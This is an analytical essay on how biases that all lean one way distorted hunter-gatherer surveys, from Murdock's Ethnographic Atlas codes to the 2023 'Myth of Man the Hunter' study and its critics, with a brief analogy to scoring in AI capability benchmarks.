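# Errors that all lean one way in the "Man the Hunter" surveys and in AI capability benchmarks

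## What "Man the Hunter" was, and which study was found to be biased

"Man the Hunter, Woman the Gatherer" is a model of how hunter-gatherers, people who live mainly on wild animals and plants, divide their work. Men hunt, and women gather plants and look after children. Anthropologists have tested the model with surveys that reduce written reports on many societies to one figure, such as the share of societies in which women hunt. They have reached confident but opposite conclusions. In *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (2024), Venkataraman, Hoffman and thirteen other anthropologists reread the sources behind one such survey and wrote that "multiple methodological failures all bias their results in the same direction".

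AI benchmarks can fail in the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its score is also a percentage calculated from many individual judgments, so if those judgments are biased in one direction, the score will be too.

The "man the hunter" model takes its name from the 1968 book *Man the Hunter*. The study that fifteen critics found to be biased was a later paper attacking that model. *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2023) reported that women hunt in most foraging societies and urged other researchers to dismantle the "man the hunter" narrative. The bias that the critics documented favoured the paper's thesis.

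In Venkataraman and colleagues' verdict, "all" refers to the failures of method, not to every mistake. They found two societies that the survey listed as having no women hunters although the sources described some, and at least eight with the opposite mistake. They wrote that they did not suspect deliberate cherry-picking, and they agreed with their opponents that forager women sometimes hunt. The 2023 team replied in August 2024 with a *Correction* (2024), which acknowledged the concerns about reliability and replicability and gave more detail on the method.

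### The 1966 conference and the 1968 book

"Man the Hunter" was a symposium at the University of Chicago, where about 75 anthropologists met from 6 to 9 April 1966 to compare what they knew about hunter-gatherers. Sol Tax, a Chicago professor who had run a symposium called The Origin of Man the year before, had the idea and organised the meeting with Richard Lee and Irven DeVore. Lee and DeVore had both studied at Berkeley under Sherwood Washburn, an influential researcher on primates and human evolution. Lee had returned in January 1965 from more than a year with the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, of the Kalahari. The organisers sent out 28 papers in advance and limited speakers to ten minutes each, which left more than ten hours for discussion.

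This account of the meeting comes mostly from *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter*, a 2026 history of the phrase by Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues. The organisers said they held the conference because fieldworkers had gathered so much new material that the old picture of hunting peoples needed re-examining, and because that way of life was disappearing.

In the title, "Man" meant humankind, as it had in Tax's earlier symposium. Lee later described it as shorthand for a humanist outlook, opposed to creationism. "Hunters" meant foragers of both sexes. The participants settled on that word for convenience, although most of the peoples they discussed lived mainly on wild plants and fish. Washburn picked the title. Several participants objected to it as sexist even then, but Lee did not feel able to overrule Washburn, who had supervised his doctorate.

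*Man the hunter* (Lee and DeVore, 1968) collected the papers. George Murdock, who had spent decades compiling tables of cultural traits, wrote an early chapter on the world's remaining hunter-gatherers. Lee wrote one called "What hunters do for a living". The contributors did not share a thesis. William Laughlin called hunting "the master behavior pattern of the human species". Washburn and Chet Lancaster traced tool use, cooperation between men and the pair bond to hunting, and argued that men enjoy killing. Lee used figures from the Kalahari to show that plants gathered by women made up most of the !Kung diet.

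The contributors also disagreed about the division of labour. Murdock found it "strikingly uniform", with women gathering and men hunting. Hitoshi Watanabe, who worked on the Ainu of northern Japan, called the consistent allocation of hunting to men a "problem". He described women who often hunted small game and who joined communal hunts for large animals among the Ainu, the Mbuti of central Africa and the Copper Inuit of the Arctic. Several contributors doubted that living foragers could reveal much about prehistory. Desmond Clark pointed out that most of them live in poor habitats and have long had contact with farming and trading neighbours. Sally Binford rejected any assumption that they are relics of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended nearly 12,000 years ago.

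The book came to stand for the male hunter because later writers often took the chapters by Laughlin and by Washburn and Lancaster as the message of the whole. Washburn and Lancaster's chapter was a late addition that nobody presented or debated in Chicago. Judging a large collection by the two chapters that best fit its title is a selection error similar to those in the surveys, but the common reading persists. According to IAI's *The myth of man the hunter*, an essay that welcomed the 2023 survey, the volume "cemented the caricatures" of male hunter and female gatherer.

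The book's critics have some evidence. Men heavily outnumbered women at the conference, some form of the word "hunt" occurs about 835 times in the volume, and Washburn and Lancaster said little about women's work. The book's defenders are not neutral either. Thirteen of the fourteen people who wrote the 2026 history also signed the 2024 critique, and they trace their own field to the Chicago meeting. Readers can easily check their account of who said what against the printed chapters, but their judgement that the male-centred chapters were a minority view is more open to argument.

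### One phrase, three meanings

The 2026 history distinguishes three things that people call "Man the Hunter". The oldest is a popular story about killer apes. Raymond Dart, who studied fossils of early human ancestors in South Africa, proposed in 1953 that those ancestors became dominant through an instinct for violence and skill with weapons, and that we still have their instincts. Robert Ardrey, a playwright and screenwriter, turned the idea into four best-selling books between 1961 and 1976. Desmond Morris, in *The Naked Ape* (1967), added the claim that females were tied almost permanently to the home base. Stanley Kubrick filmed the story in 1968 as the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where an ape picks up a bone and discovers that it can be a weapon. The historian Stefanos Geroulanos (2024) had this version in mind when he wrote of a "Man the Hunter" theory in which early men led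 hunts and wars while women gathered and kept the hearth.

Many anthropologists never accepted it. Washburn himself argued in 1957 that Dart's ape-men were more likely prey than predators. The 1968 volume mentions Ardrey only once, with hostility, and never mentions Dart. Ardrey was contemptuous in return. He went through Lee's figures on plant foods in some detail, then dismissed them without offering credible figures against them.

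"Man the Hunter" also refers to the conference and its book, and finally to the research that came out of them. After 1966 the organisers, their students and many others went to live with foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania, the Ache of Paraguay and the Batek of Malaysia. They weighed food, timed work and asked how people's choices fitted the places where they lived, an approach that anthropologists call human behavioural ecology. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude from this work that women do hunt, and that the important division is between risky and reliable ways of getting food, which matches neither the killer-ape story nor its simple reversal. Men more often go after large game, which provides a lot of food when a hunt succeeds, but these hunts often fail.

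In *Hunting 'Man the Hunter'*, a magazine essay from the same year, Venkataraman (2026) instead describes the last meaning as an empirical pattern among hunting and gathering societies. This wording is more useful for the surveys because counting societies can test a pattern, but not a conference or a film. Anderson and colleagues set out to test the pattern, the "separate subsistence roles for females and males", and cited the 1968 book as one of the influential texts behind it, so a finding about the pattern could easily be mistaken for a refutation of the book. Whether the three meanings can be separated so neatly is still under discussion. *This is not only about a ~60 year old conference and book* (2026), a commentary on the history, appeared in the same journal that July.

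### How reports on societies become a percentage

A cross-cultural survey is a synthesis, a study that combines many existing reports into one general finding. The researchers draw a sample of societies from a full list, called the sampling frame. For each society in the sample, they look for an ethnography, an account by someone who lived with the people and wrote down what they did. A coder reads the ethnography and follows a stated rule to give the society a code, which is a category or a number. The researchers then calculate the share of societies with each code.

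Coding deliberately discards almost everything in the text. Lee (2026), in *The Leakey Foundation Oral History of Human Origins Research*, recounts a story that his colleagues in the Berkeley department told as a joke about Alfred Kroeber, the leading authority on the native peoples of California. Robert Heizer, a student of Kroeber's in the 1930s, asked what to record about how those peoples got their food. Kroeber told him not to worry about that and to bring back the checklists, which marked traits such as twilled basketry and thunderbird mythology as present or absent. An entry for whether women hunt has the same form, and "present" can cover anything from one old anecdote to a daily habit.

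The rule also leaves room for judgement. For example, Anderson and colleagues cite a report that among the Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia, women regularly hunted small animals while large game was a man's business. They counted the Tiwi as a society where women hunt small game. When Venkataraman and colleagues recoded the survey from its cited sources, they contradicted that coding for both small and large game, entering "no evidence" for small and medium game and "rarely" for large game.

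An AI benchmark has the same parts, with a scorer in place of the coder. The scorer is the test, answer key, person or model that determines whether an AI system's output counts as a success.

| | Survey of societies | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One society | One task |
| Sampling frame | The list of societies from which the sample comes | The range of tasks for which the benchmark stands |
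| Evidence | An ethnographer's text | The AI system's output |
| Who decides | A coder | A scorer |
| Result | Share of societies coded "yes" | Share of tasks scored as successes |

The foraging surveys and the AI benchmarks differ most in their sampling frames. Ethnographers have described about 300 foraging societies, probably more, and a researcher can list them by name. Nobody has a list of all programming jobs, so developers of programming benchmarks usually have to choose tasks without one.

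### Two kinds of error

Lee's own fieldwork is a small example of a measurement going wrong. In July 1964 Lee kept a work diary in a !Kung camp, asking everyone who left whether they were going hunting, gathering or visiting. The totals were startlingly low, at under 20 hours of work a week for women and about 27 for men.

Some entries in a diary like that will be wrong by accident. A woman who said she was visiting might gather nuts on the way, and a man who said he was hunting might spend the afternoon resting. Random errors like these fall on either side of the truth, and they come closer to balancing out as the diary covers more days.

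Lee's first rule for the diary counted anyone who stayed in camp as not working. As Lee says in the interview, people in camp may well be working, since they build and repair huts, make tools and do housework. The rule can therefore only make the total hours of work too low. If camp work took 15 hours a week, the diary would miss those hours every week, and a full year of careful entries would give a steady weekly figure that was still 15 hours too low. This kind of error, called directional bias, pushes a result one way and does not shrink as cases are added.

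A survey with many scattered mistakes can still be close to the truth, so the critics' charge that the errors lean "in the same direction" is more serious than a long list of errors would be.

### The surveys of 1968, 1978 and 2023

In the 1968 volume, Lee compared foraging societies around the world and concluded that gathering supplied more of their food, on average, than hunting. In 1978 Carol Ember, another American anthropologist, returned to the collection Lee had used, Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, which codes traits for over a thousand societies. She concluded that men usually brought in more of the food than women. Anderson and colleagues started from D-PLACE, an online database that combines the *Atlas* with other coded collections, and reported in 2023 that women hunted in 50 of 63 foraging societies, or 79 percent.

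Lee and Ember asked who feeds the group, while "The Myth of Man the Hunter" (2023) examined whether women hunt at all. Women could hunt in nearly every society surveyed and still supply very little of the meat.

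## Three readings of the same atlas, 1968 to 1981

Lee's case for gathering and Ember's case for men as the main providers both rest on the codes in Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*. In *On the Relative Contribution of Men and Women to Subsistence Among Hunter-Gatherers* (1981), the anthropologist Eugene Hunn replied that Ember was right if one accepted the codes at face value and the mix of societies as representative, but he accepted neither.

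### What the digits stand for

The 1967 book lists 862 societies, and later versions list more, with 1,267 in a revision and 1,291 in the copy that *D-PLACE* holds. Murdock rated how much each society depended on gathering, hunting, fishing, herding and farming for food. Each rating is a digit that stands for a range of percentages. A 0 means 0 to 5 percent, a 1 means 6 to 15, a 2 means 16 to 25, and so on up to 9, which means 86 to 100. Researchers who want only hunter-gatherers pick the societies with a 0 for both herding and farming.

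The Sanpoil, who lived on the Columbia River in what is now Washington State, have the code 32500. Murdock thus estimated that they got 26 to 35 percent of their subsistence from gathering, 16 to 25 percent from hunting and 46 to 55 percent from fishing, with almost nothing from herding or farming.

The five digits have to add up to ten, so if an ethnographer overrates one food source, such as fishing, the score for another, such as gathering or hunting, will be too low. A 5 covers shares both just below and just above half, so it cannot show whether a society got most of its food from that source.

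The columns also cover more than their names suggest. Cordain and colleagues (2000) explain in *Plant-animal subsistence ratios and macronutrient energy estimations in worldwide hunter-gatherer diets* that "gathering" includes small land animals such as insects and reptiles as well as plants, and "fishing" includes collecting shellfish and pursuing large sea animals.

Murdock never said whether the percentages were shares of weight, calories or something vaguer. Cordain's team looked at more than 400 of the original references and found that many of the estimates were based on weight. They concluded that in almost all cases the code was Murdock's subjective approximation of what an ethnographer had observed.

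### Lee's 58 societies

In the 1968 chapter, Lee argued against two assumptions, that foragers depend mainly on game and that their life is a hard struggle to survive. The main evidence was the !Kung diary and food figures. To show that the !Kung were not unusual, Lee added a survey of 58 societies from the *Atlas*. Gathering was the main source of food more often than hunting or fishing, and men's hunting and fishing supplied most of the diet only above about 40 degrees of latitude.

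Ember objected to two of the choices behind this result. Lee had used fewer of the *Atlas*'s North American societies, and had moved shellfishing from the "fishing" column to the "gathering" column.

Much of the North American record comes from the Arctic, the northern forests and the salmon rivers of the Pacific coast, where people had plenty of fish or game and relatively few edible plants. Leaving out some of those societies raises the average for gathering, even if all the codes stay the same.

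Moving shellfish from fishing to gathering changes the codes. A coastal society might have a 3 for gathering, a 2 for hunting and a 5 for fishing, with shellfish accounting for two of the five fishing points. After the move it has a 5 for gathering and a 3 for fishing, so it is classed as a gathering society instead of a fishing one. Inland societies stay as they were. No society can lose gathering points this way, so the change can only push the result towards gathering.

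Moving shellfish into "gathering" was a mistake for a study of what foragers eat, because a mussel is an animal and most readers take "gathering" to mean plants. For a study of whether women or men bring the food home, it matters more who collects the shellfish. Where women collect them, Murdock's column is the misleading one, because it groups their shellfish with the seals that men harpoon.

Cordain and colleagues point out that Lee's tally also counted hunting and fishing separately, which favored gathering as much as either of the problems Ember raised. A society might score 4 for gathering, 3 for hunting and 3 for fishing. Gathering would be its largest single source of food, yet about 60 percent of its food would come from hunting and fishing. Such cases are probably common. Across the 229 hunter-gatherer societies in the revised *Atlas*, Cordain's team found that gathering, hunting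 and fishing each had a median in the 26 to 35 percent band. When they combined hunting and fishing, the median rose to 66 to 75 percent.

### Ember's recount

In "Myths about Hunter-Gatherers" (1978), Ember used all 181 societies in the *Atlas* with no herding or farming, and kept Murdock's classification of shellfish. Gathering supplied more than half the calories in only 10 percent of these societies, and men contributed more than women in 83 percent.

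Other researchers accepted the recount. Kelly (2013), in the standard textbook *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, cites it as showing that an emphasis on plant food and women's labour does not fit all hunter-gatherers, even at lower latitudes. Cordain and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 229 societies. In 73 percent of them, people got more than half their food from animals, and in 14 percent they got more than half from gathering.

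The 10 percent figure depends on where the line is drawn. Hunn later tabulated the same 181 societies and found that 42, or 23 percent, had a gathering code of 5 or more. About two dozen societies must therefore have a code of exactly 5, the band that straddles one half. Changing the wording from "gathering supplied more than half" to "gathering supplied about half or more" adds all of them and more than doubles the share, with no new evidence. Gathering is still the minority case on either wording, so Ember's main result survives.

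Ember also argued that the *Atlas* was more trustworthy than a sample one researcher had put together. She believed that large data banks are unlikely to be badly biased because they aren't compiled with a particular hypothesis in mind. Murdock's coders were not trying to prove anything about men and women, whereas Lee had a thesis and made choices that suited it.

That is a good reason to prefer Murdock's original columns to Lee's altered ones, but we learn little from it about the ethnographers Murdock relied on, whom Hunn examined.

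### Salmon and roots on the Columbia Plateau

Hunn chose the region where he did his fieldwork, the plateau between the Rocky Mountains and the coastal ranges that is drained by the Columbia and Fraser rivers. It covers 750,000 square kilometres of British Columbia, Washington, Idaho and Oregon, and 13 of Ember's 181 societies lived there. Murdock rated none of them above 3 for gathering, which means at most 35 percent. The fishing ratings averaged 44 percent.

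For salmon, Hunn began with an earlier researcher's estimates of how much each person ate in a year, which for the Sanpoil was 500 pounds. About 80 percent of a salmon is edible, and Hunn's samples averaged 170 kilocalories per 100 grams. That makes 845 kilocalories per person per day. But salmon use up their own flesh on the way to their spawning grounds and lose about three quarters of their calories by the end, so a fish caught far upstream is much poorer food than one caught near the sea. For the Columbia groups Hunn assumed that the loss grew with distance:

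share of needs met by salmon = daily calories × (1 − 0.75 × fraction of the journey completed) ÷ 2,000

The Sanpoil fished about halfway up the Columbia, so the calculation is 845 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.51) ÷ 2,000, or 26 percent. Murdock rates their fishing at 46 to 55 percent.

Salmon averaged 26 percent of calorie needs across the 13 societies, compared with 44 percent in the *Atlas*. Its share was lower than the fishing rating in every society except the Thompson of British Columbia, where it was 62 percent against a rating of about 50.

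The comparison is a little unfair to Murdock, whose column covers all fish. Hunn thought that waste, scavengers and the burning of dried salmon as fuel would roughly cancel out the other species, except for groups with little access to salmon. He estimated that three such groups, the Coeur d'Alene, the Flathead and the Kutenai, got 6 percent or less of their calories from salmon. Without them, the average for salmon rises to 33 percent and the average fishing rating to 46, which narrows the gap from 18 points to 13.

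Hunn argued that in the southern half of the plateau, roots supplied most of the food that fish did not: biscuitroots (members of the carrot family), bitterroot and camas bulbs. Hunn collected harvest figures from missionaries, travellers and ethnographers and checked them by digging. A Umatilla woman using a steel digging stick at a normal pace got 3.79 kilograms of peeled roots in an hour. By timing each root, Hunn calculated a rate of 3.96 kilograms an hour. At that rate, a day of seven and a half hours yields about 30 kilograms, or a bushel, which is what the ethnographer Verne Ray reported in 1933 for a good day among the Sanpoil.

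The Sanpoil dug roots for 30 to 40 days each spring. At 30 kilograms a day, one woman would bring in about 1,050 kilograms. Hunn assumed each woman fed four people, so her spring roots gave each person about 800 kilocalories a day over the year. For the southern groups together, Hunn estimated 900 kilocalories a day from spring roots, 400 from camas and 50 from huckleberries. The total of 1,350 is 67.5 percent of the 2,000 a person needs. Murdock had rated gathering at about 30 percent for eight of these societies.

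These numbers are rough and do not all fit together. Hunn's estimates for the Tenino are 37 percent of calories from salmon and 67.5 percent from plants, which add up to more than 100 percent without counting deer. Either one of the harvest estimates is too high or people ate more than the 2,000 kilocalories a day that Hunn adopted as a minimum requirement. At 2,500 kilocalories, the plant share drops to 54 percent. But for plants to supply only 35 percent of 2,000 kilocalories, Murdock's upper limit, Hunn would have to have overestimated the plant harvest almost twofold.

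Hunn raised most of the other reasons for caution. Smallpox had reached the region before 1780 and most of its people were on reservations by 1900, so the evidence comes from scattered early reports and the memories of old people. Women could not dig every day of the season because they also had to preserve the fish and game. However, Hunn used short seasons and left out many plants that people ate on the spot. The result holds only for the southern plateau, since the northern groups generally lacked these roots and hunted more.

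Hunn concluded from the estimates only that nobody could safely read the *Atlas*'s digits as calories, as Ember had, and not that the *Atlas* was wrong. Salmon gave people protein that the roots lacked, and game could keep them alive when other food was short. An observer who called the Sanpoil "dependent" on salmon may have been using the word sensibly.

### How an honest code inherits a lean

The Sanpoil code shows that the error started in the ethnography. Ray called gathering "a valuable supplement to the meat and fish" in the Sanpoil diet, and gave 20 pages each to fishing and hunting but only nine to plants. Murdock's code, 32500, is a fair translation of that summary, but the details in the same book contradict it. Ray describes how the entire Sanpoil population moved to the root grounds every April, where the women dug for more than a month to gather a year's supply.

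Hunn thought that ethnographers and the people they interviewed both preferred to talk about the less predictable foods, which are usually the ones men go after. Lee had noticed the same habit among the !Kung. Studies of the plateau's economy had concentrated almost entirely on salmon. The researcher whose salmon figures Hunn used had assumed that the local plants, including camas and bitterroot, were low in calories, but Hunn wrote that this was wrong for camas.

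None of these people needed a hypothesis about the sexes to make the same mistake. Ember's argument addresses the bias that a coder who wants a particular answer could introduce into a data bank, but not the bias that arises when many observers find the same things interesting. Their errors then lean the same way, as they did in 12 of 13 societies here.

If a coder moved all eight southern plateau societies into the group with a gathering code of 5 or more, Ember's count for that group would grow from 42 to 50 of the 181 societies, or from 23 to 28 percent. The group would reach half only if similar errors turned up in about 40 more societies, and those could hardly be in the Arctic. Hunn's "serious doubts about the general validity" of the codes are reasonable, but errors in eight neighbouring societies don't show how much error there is in the rest. There are hints of similar errors on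 the Northwest Coast, where Murdock rated gathering below 5 in all 32 societies. Later research has made plants look more important there. *Long-Term Animal Harvesting and the "Plant Paradigm"* describes them as a staple that people actively managed, though a staple can still be well under half the diet.

Some faults in the codes lean the other way. Kelly cites work by Brian Hayden in which hunted food averaged only 35 percent of forager diets by weight but met at least half the calorie needs of many groups. So where Murdock's sources went by weight, the codes may well underrate meat, although this depends on the plants. The wild fruits and tubers in Cordain's tables have about 4 kilojoules per gram and the nuts almost 13, so weighing food would underrate nuts as well. The gathering column also includes insects and lizards, so anyone who reads it as plants, as Cordain's team did, counts those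 animals as plant food.

Measured diets don't rely on the atlas's codes. *The paradoxical nature of hunter-gatherer diets*, a 2002 review by Cordain and others, found 13 quantitative studies, in which animal food supplied 65 percent of the energy on average. That counts against the idea that plants would dominate everywhere if someone weighed the food. But 13 studies is a small sample, and their average depends on which climates they come from, as Ember's did.

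### Which hunter-gatherers?

Hunn also objected to the mix of societies. Of Ember's 181, 152 (84 percent) were North American, while North America accounted for only a quarter of the *Atlas*. California alone had 30, one more than all the continents outside North America combined.

Hunn counted the societies with a gathering code of 5 or more by region and latitude. The row for the rest of the world follows by subtraction.

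| Hunter-gatherers in the *Atlas* | Societies | Gathering rated 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 181 | 42 (23%) |
| North America | 152 | 32 (21%) |
| Rest of the world | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| At or above 42° latitude | 103 | 2 (2%) |
| Below 42° latitude | 78 | 40 (51%) |

Latitude matters far more than continent. Excluding every North American society would have raised the share only from 23 to 34 percent, while excluding the cold places raises it to 51. Ember was right that using fewer North American societies favours gathering, but the size of the effect depends on which ones Lee dropped. Murdock gave gathering a 5 or more in 18 of the 30 Californian societies and in none of the 37 Arctic and Subarctic ones, so dropping Californians would have hurt Lee's case.

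Giving North America less weight distorts the result if the claim is about the foraging societies that ethnographers have described. Each of those societies should count once, so Ember's 83 percent is the better answer, subject to errors in the codes.

Most readers of such surveys, though, want to know about foragers in general or about human ancestors, and for those purposes the *Atlas* is a lopsided sample. Lee and DeVore's introduction to the 1968 volume pointed out that hunters had covered most of the habitable world in 10,000 BC and had generally done best in the regions that later supported the densest farming populations. By 1900, when serious fieldwork began, much of this way of life was gone. Hardly any foragers remained in most of Eurasia, because states had absorbed or replaced them long before. Weighting the sample can only partly correct for this, because it can't add the missing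 peoples of Eurasia. It would also magnify some mistakes. If North America and the rest of the world each counted for half, each of the 29 societies elsewhere would weigh about five times as much as a North American one, and so would any mistake in its code.

Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, did the weighting more carefully by first deciding what the sample was for. He assembled data on 478 foraging societies and kept them all when studying how people adapt to different environments. To study early humans, he excluded groups that hunted from horseback, since the Plains Indians took up mounted bison hunting only in the 1700s, and groups in cold climates, since modern humans moved into very cold regions only in the last 30,000 years.

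In the full sample gathering averages 51 percent of the diet in the Old World and 30 percent in the New. Among the warm-climate groups without horses the two figures are 55 and 49, so most of the difference between the hemispheres disappears. The average for all the warm-climate groups is 52 percent. Men's contribution to the diet falls from 62 percent in the full sample to 54 percent in the warm one, although Marlowe had that figure for only 61 of the warm-climate societies. (Both averages can be above half because they come from different sets of societies, and because men gather too.)

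The best reading of these tables, then, is that gathering supplied about half the food in the climates where humans evolved, with a lot of variation between societies. That is well above the share Ember gives gathering, but it is not the clear majority that would support Lee. It also doesn't show that women fed the group.

However, Marlowe's numbers are not an independent check on Murdock's. Marlowe borrowed heavily from compilations by Lewis Binford and Robert Kelly, who had both relied heavily on the *Atlas*, and added more data from the *Atlas* itself. Choosing the right societies can correct the mix of climates, but if later tables carried over Ray's low opinion of Sanpoil roots, it still affects the average.

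## How the 2023 survey chose its societies

Anderson and colleagues went back to the ethnographies for their survey of women's hunting, which is one way to avoid inheriting Murdock's judgements. Robert Kelly, whose textbook endorsed Ember's recount, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023) that "no one" had systematically tallied what those reports said about women. He said anthropologists had formed their views on who hunts from fieldwork and from impressions of the reports. Kelly later signed the critique of the survey.

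### From 391 societies to 63

The team began with D-PLACE, which covers more than 1,400 societies, and picked 391 foraging societies from around the world. For each one, they followed up the references in D-PLACE and in a compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford, and searched digital archives. They found "explicit data on hunting" for 63 societies, and the headline figure of 79 percent (50 of 63) is based on these.

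The survey left out the other 328 societies, 84 percent of the list. If the societies with good data are like the ones without, the 63 that remained are enough to estimate the percentage of societies where women hunted to within about ten percentage points either way. But if a society was more likely to be included when its women hunted, the estimate is too high.

The survey at least avoided the heavy North American weighting of Ember's sample. North America supplied 19 of the 63 societies (30 percent, compared with 84 percent of Ember's), Australia 15 and Africa 12. Women hunted in 17 of the 19 North American societies and 11 of the 12 African ones, but in only two of the five Asian ones. The mix of continents isn't the problem, because weighting the paper's six regions equally would still put the share of societies where women hunted at 76 percent.

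The rule for keeping a society in the sample is harder to determine. Anderson and colleagues wrote that reports "needed to include explicit information" that females went on hunting trips and helped to track, find or kill the animals. This must describe what counted as evidence that women hunted, because the sample also includes 13 societies without women hunters. To classify a society as one where women did not hunt, they looked for written statements that women "were excluded" from hunting or even forbidden to hunt. The senior author, Cara Wall-Scheffler, described a stricter rule to the newspaper *El País*. According to Venkataraman and colleagues, she said the team threw out studies that lacked tables, statistics or details.

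The 2024 *Correction* describes the procedure more fully. The team kept groups for which D-PLACE pointed to some literature on subsistence, then looked for books and papers on how each group got its food, and dropped any group for which they found none. Finally, they dropped the groups for which they couldn't establish the gender of the hunters, which fixed the sample size. They gave no count for the earlier steps. Venkataraman and colleagues had already tried to rebuild the list of 391 from D-PLACE but failed for lack of detail.

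### A "no" needed more evidence than a "yes"

The *Correction* also lists what the team had accepted as evidence. They counted a society as one where women hunt if a source described women killing land animals or birds. To count it as one where only men hunt, they needed a source that either identified men as the hunters and clearly explained what the women were doing instead, or credited men with all the meat in every season.

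Suppose one ethnographer mentions in passing that a woman clubbed a hare, and another, writing about a different people, that the men went out after antelope. The first remark is enough for a "yes" on whether women hunted, but the second isn't enough for a "no", because the women might have been hunting too. The team also wrote that they included a group any time a source specified the gender of the people killing animals. That would let the antelope hunters into the sample, but the team didn't explain how they would have coded them.

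It is reasonable to be strict about a "no", since an ethnographer who never mentions women hunting may not have paid attention to women. But the rule discards doubtful cases only when they point to "no". A society where women never hunt therefore needs a more thorough ethnographer to get into the sample than one where they sometimes do. Many ethnographies may describe the men's hunts at length and the women's work hardly at all. Venkataraman and colleagues themselves agree that past research on foragers overemphasized hunting and men's labour.

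The team generally stopped reading about a group once they had found a table of who provided which food or, failing that, a passage explaining it. Another book might have changed a "no" to a "yes", since a description of a single woman with a spear was enough, but no further reading could have changed a "yes" to a "no". Stopping early can therefore only have made the survey miss women hunters, which works against its thesis.

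The way the team found its sources probably had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Venkataraman and colleagues counted 14 societies for which the survey cited the same review article, Robert Brightman's 1996 discussion of the sexual division of foraging labour. The main table in the 2023 paper lists Brightman as a reference for eight societies, and women hunt in all eight. An author arguing about why men do most of the hunting has good reason to collect exceptions, so anyone who finds societies through such a review will find many of them, even without intending to. Without those eight societies the figure would be 76 percent (42 of 55), but other sources that the team may have found in the same way, such as articles about women hunters, could still affect it.

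### Societies added, left out and counted twice

Venkataraman and colleagues checked the survey's list against D-PLACE and two large compilations of foraging data, by Koster and colleagues (2020) and Kraft and colleagues (2021). They found that the survey included some societies it should have left out, omitted some it should have included, and listed some more than once. The table shows how much each error matters, assuming the survey coded each society correctly, which the critics also dispute.

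| Change to the sample | Women hunt | Societies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 50 | 63 | 79% |
| Remove the 22 societies not found in D-PLACE | 32 | 41 | 78% |
| Merge !Kung with Ju/'hoansi and Agta with Ayta | 48 | 61 | 79% |
| Merge all the related groups that the critics name | 44 | 57 | 77% |
| Add 9 omitted societies whose sources deny that women hunted | 50 | 72 | 69% |
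| Add all 18 omitted D-PLACE societies as "no" | 50 | 81 | 62% |

The 22 outsiders look like the worst fault, because Anderson and colleagues had presented all 63 societies as coming from the list of 391. Women hunt in 18 of the 22, and the critics wrote that this "implies biased selection". But 18 of 22 is 82 percent, and the survey's D-PLACE societies come out at 78 percent, so the outsiders hardly differ from the rest. If the team's search favoured societies with women hunters, it did so about as much inside the database as outside it. The outsiders do more damage to the account of the method. At most 41 of the 391 societies can have yielded usable data, and the team didn't explain how they chose the others. (The critics matched societies by name, so a few of the 22 may be in D-PLACE under a different one.)

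Double counting matters even less for the percentage. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting one case, or several closely related ones, as if they were independent. The survey lists the !Kung and the Ju/'hoansi separately, although they are the same people. The critics make the same complaint about the Agta and the Ayta of the Philippines, but that pair is more arguable. In the 2023 post *Debunking a debunking*, Venkataraman notes that the survey cites one article for both, but describes the article as covering the Pinatubo people of western Luzon and the Agta of the north-east, which sounds like two peoples.

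The critics also name four related groups in the forests of central Africa, the Efe, Mbuti, Sua and Bambote, and two in Western Australia, the Mardudjara and the Martu. They concede that the Efe and the Mbuti may deserve separate entries, because the Efe traditionally hunt with bows and the Mbuti mostly with nets. All ten of these entries are a "yes", so the duplicates can only raise the figure, but merging every group lowers it by only two points.

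Entries for related societies make the sample look larger than it is. Neighbouring peoples may hunt alike because they learned from each other or share ancestors, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. Four entries from one forest are therefore weaker evidence than four from different continents.

The survey's serious fault is the societies it left out. Venkataraman and colleagues found 18 missing societies that are in D-PLACE and have detailed published data on hunting. For nine of them, including the G/wi of the Kalahari and the Onge of the Andaman Islands, the sources state explicitly that women did not hunt. For the other nine, the sources mention only men hunting. Adding the first nine to the survey lowers the share of societies with reports of women hunting to 69 percent.

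The other nine count under one sentence of the *Correction* but may not under another. Their sources specify that men did the killing, which was supposed to be enough to include a group. But coding a society "no" also required a clear account of what the women were doing, and the critics don't give one for each society. The range of 62 to 69 percent is therefore a fair measure of this fault.

The critics could have checked more of the societies that the survey left out. The two compilations cover 60 societies between them, and the survey used only 18. Counting the other 42 as "no" would lower the figure to 48 percent (50 of 105). That is too low, because the critics say that women's hunting in the societies they checked is either rare or unreported, and the survey's rule would have counted "rare" as a "yes".

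The compilations are also a poor place to look for women hunters. Koster's team wanted data on how hunting skill changes over a lifetime, and most of the hunters they had data on were men. Searching there for societies the survey missed will therefore mostly turn up ones counted as a "no" for women hunting. The survey also omits some societies with women hunters. The Slavey of northern Canada aren't among its 63 societies, but Slavey widows without a regular supply of meat learned to shoot rabbits, according to a report that Venkataraman's group collected for its own survey. Nobody has counted omissions of this kind, so the table's adjustment for omitted societies is one-sided too.

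Anderson and colleagues tested whether more than half of hunter-gatherer communities expect women to contribute to hunting. Their hypothesis would still hold at 62 percent, if the codes are right, but would fail at 48 percent. So the sampling faults that the critics documented in D-PLACE weaken the headline figure a good deal but don't reverse the conclusion.

The critics argued that a different choice of societies would have given a much lower number. They did not suspect deliberate cherry-picking, and they sympathised with the team over the difficulty of working with large ethnographic databases.

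### What counts as a forager

The critics also objected that five of the 63 societies aren't foragers. The Kikuyu of Kenya and the Iroquois of North America are farmers, and the Wopkaimin of New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Matses of Peru combine hunting with gardening. Anthropologists who compare societies usually reserve "hunter-gatherer" for people who get at least 90 percent of their diet from wild food.

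Anderson and colleagues replied in the *Correction* that many anthropologists also use "forager" for small-scale societies that hunt and gather for part of the year and grow some crops. They added that the five groups could not have skewed the result, because women hunt in 80 percent of them, the same as in the whole sample. Their arithmetic is right. Women hunt in four of the five groups, all but the Kikuyu, and without all five the figure is still 79 percent, or 46 of 58.

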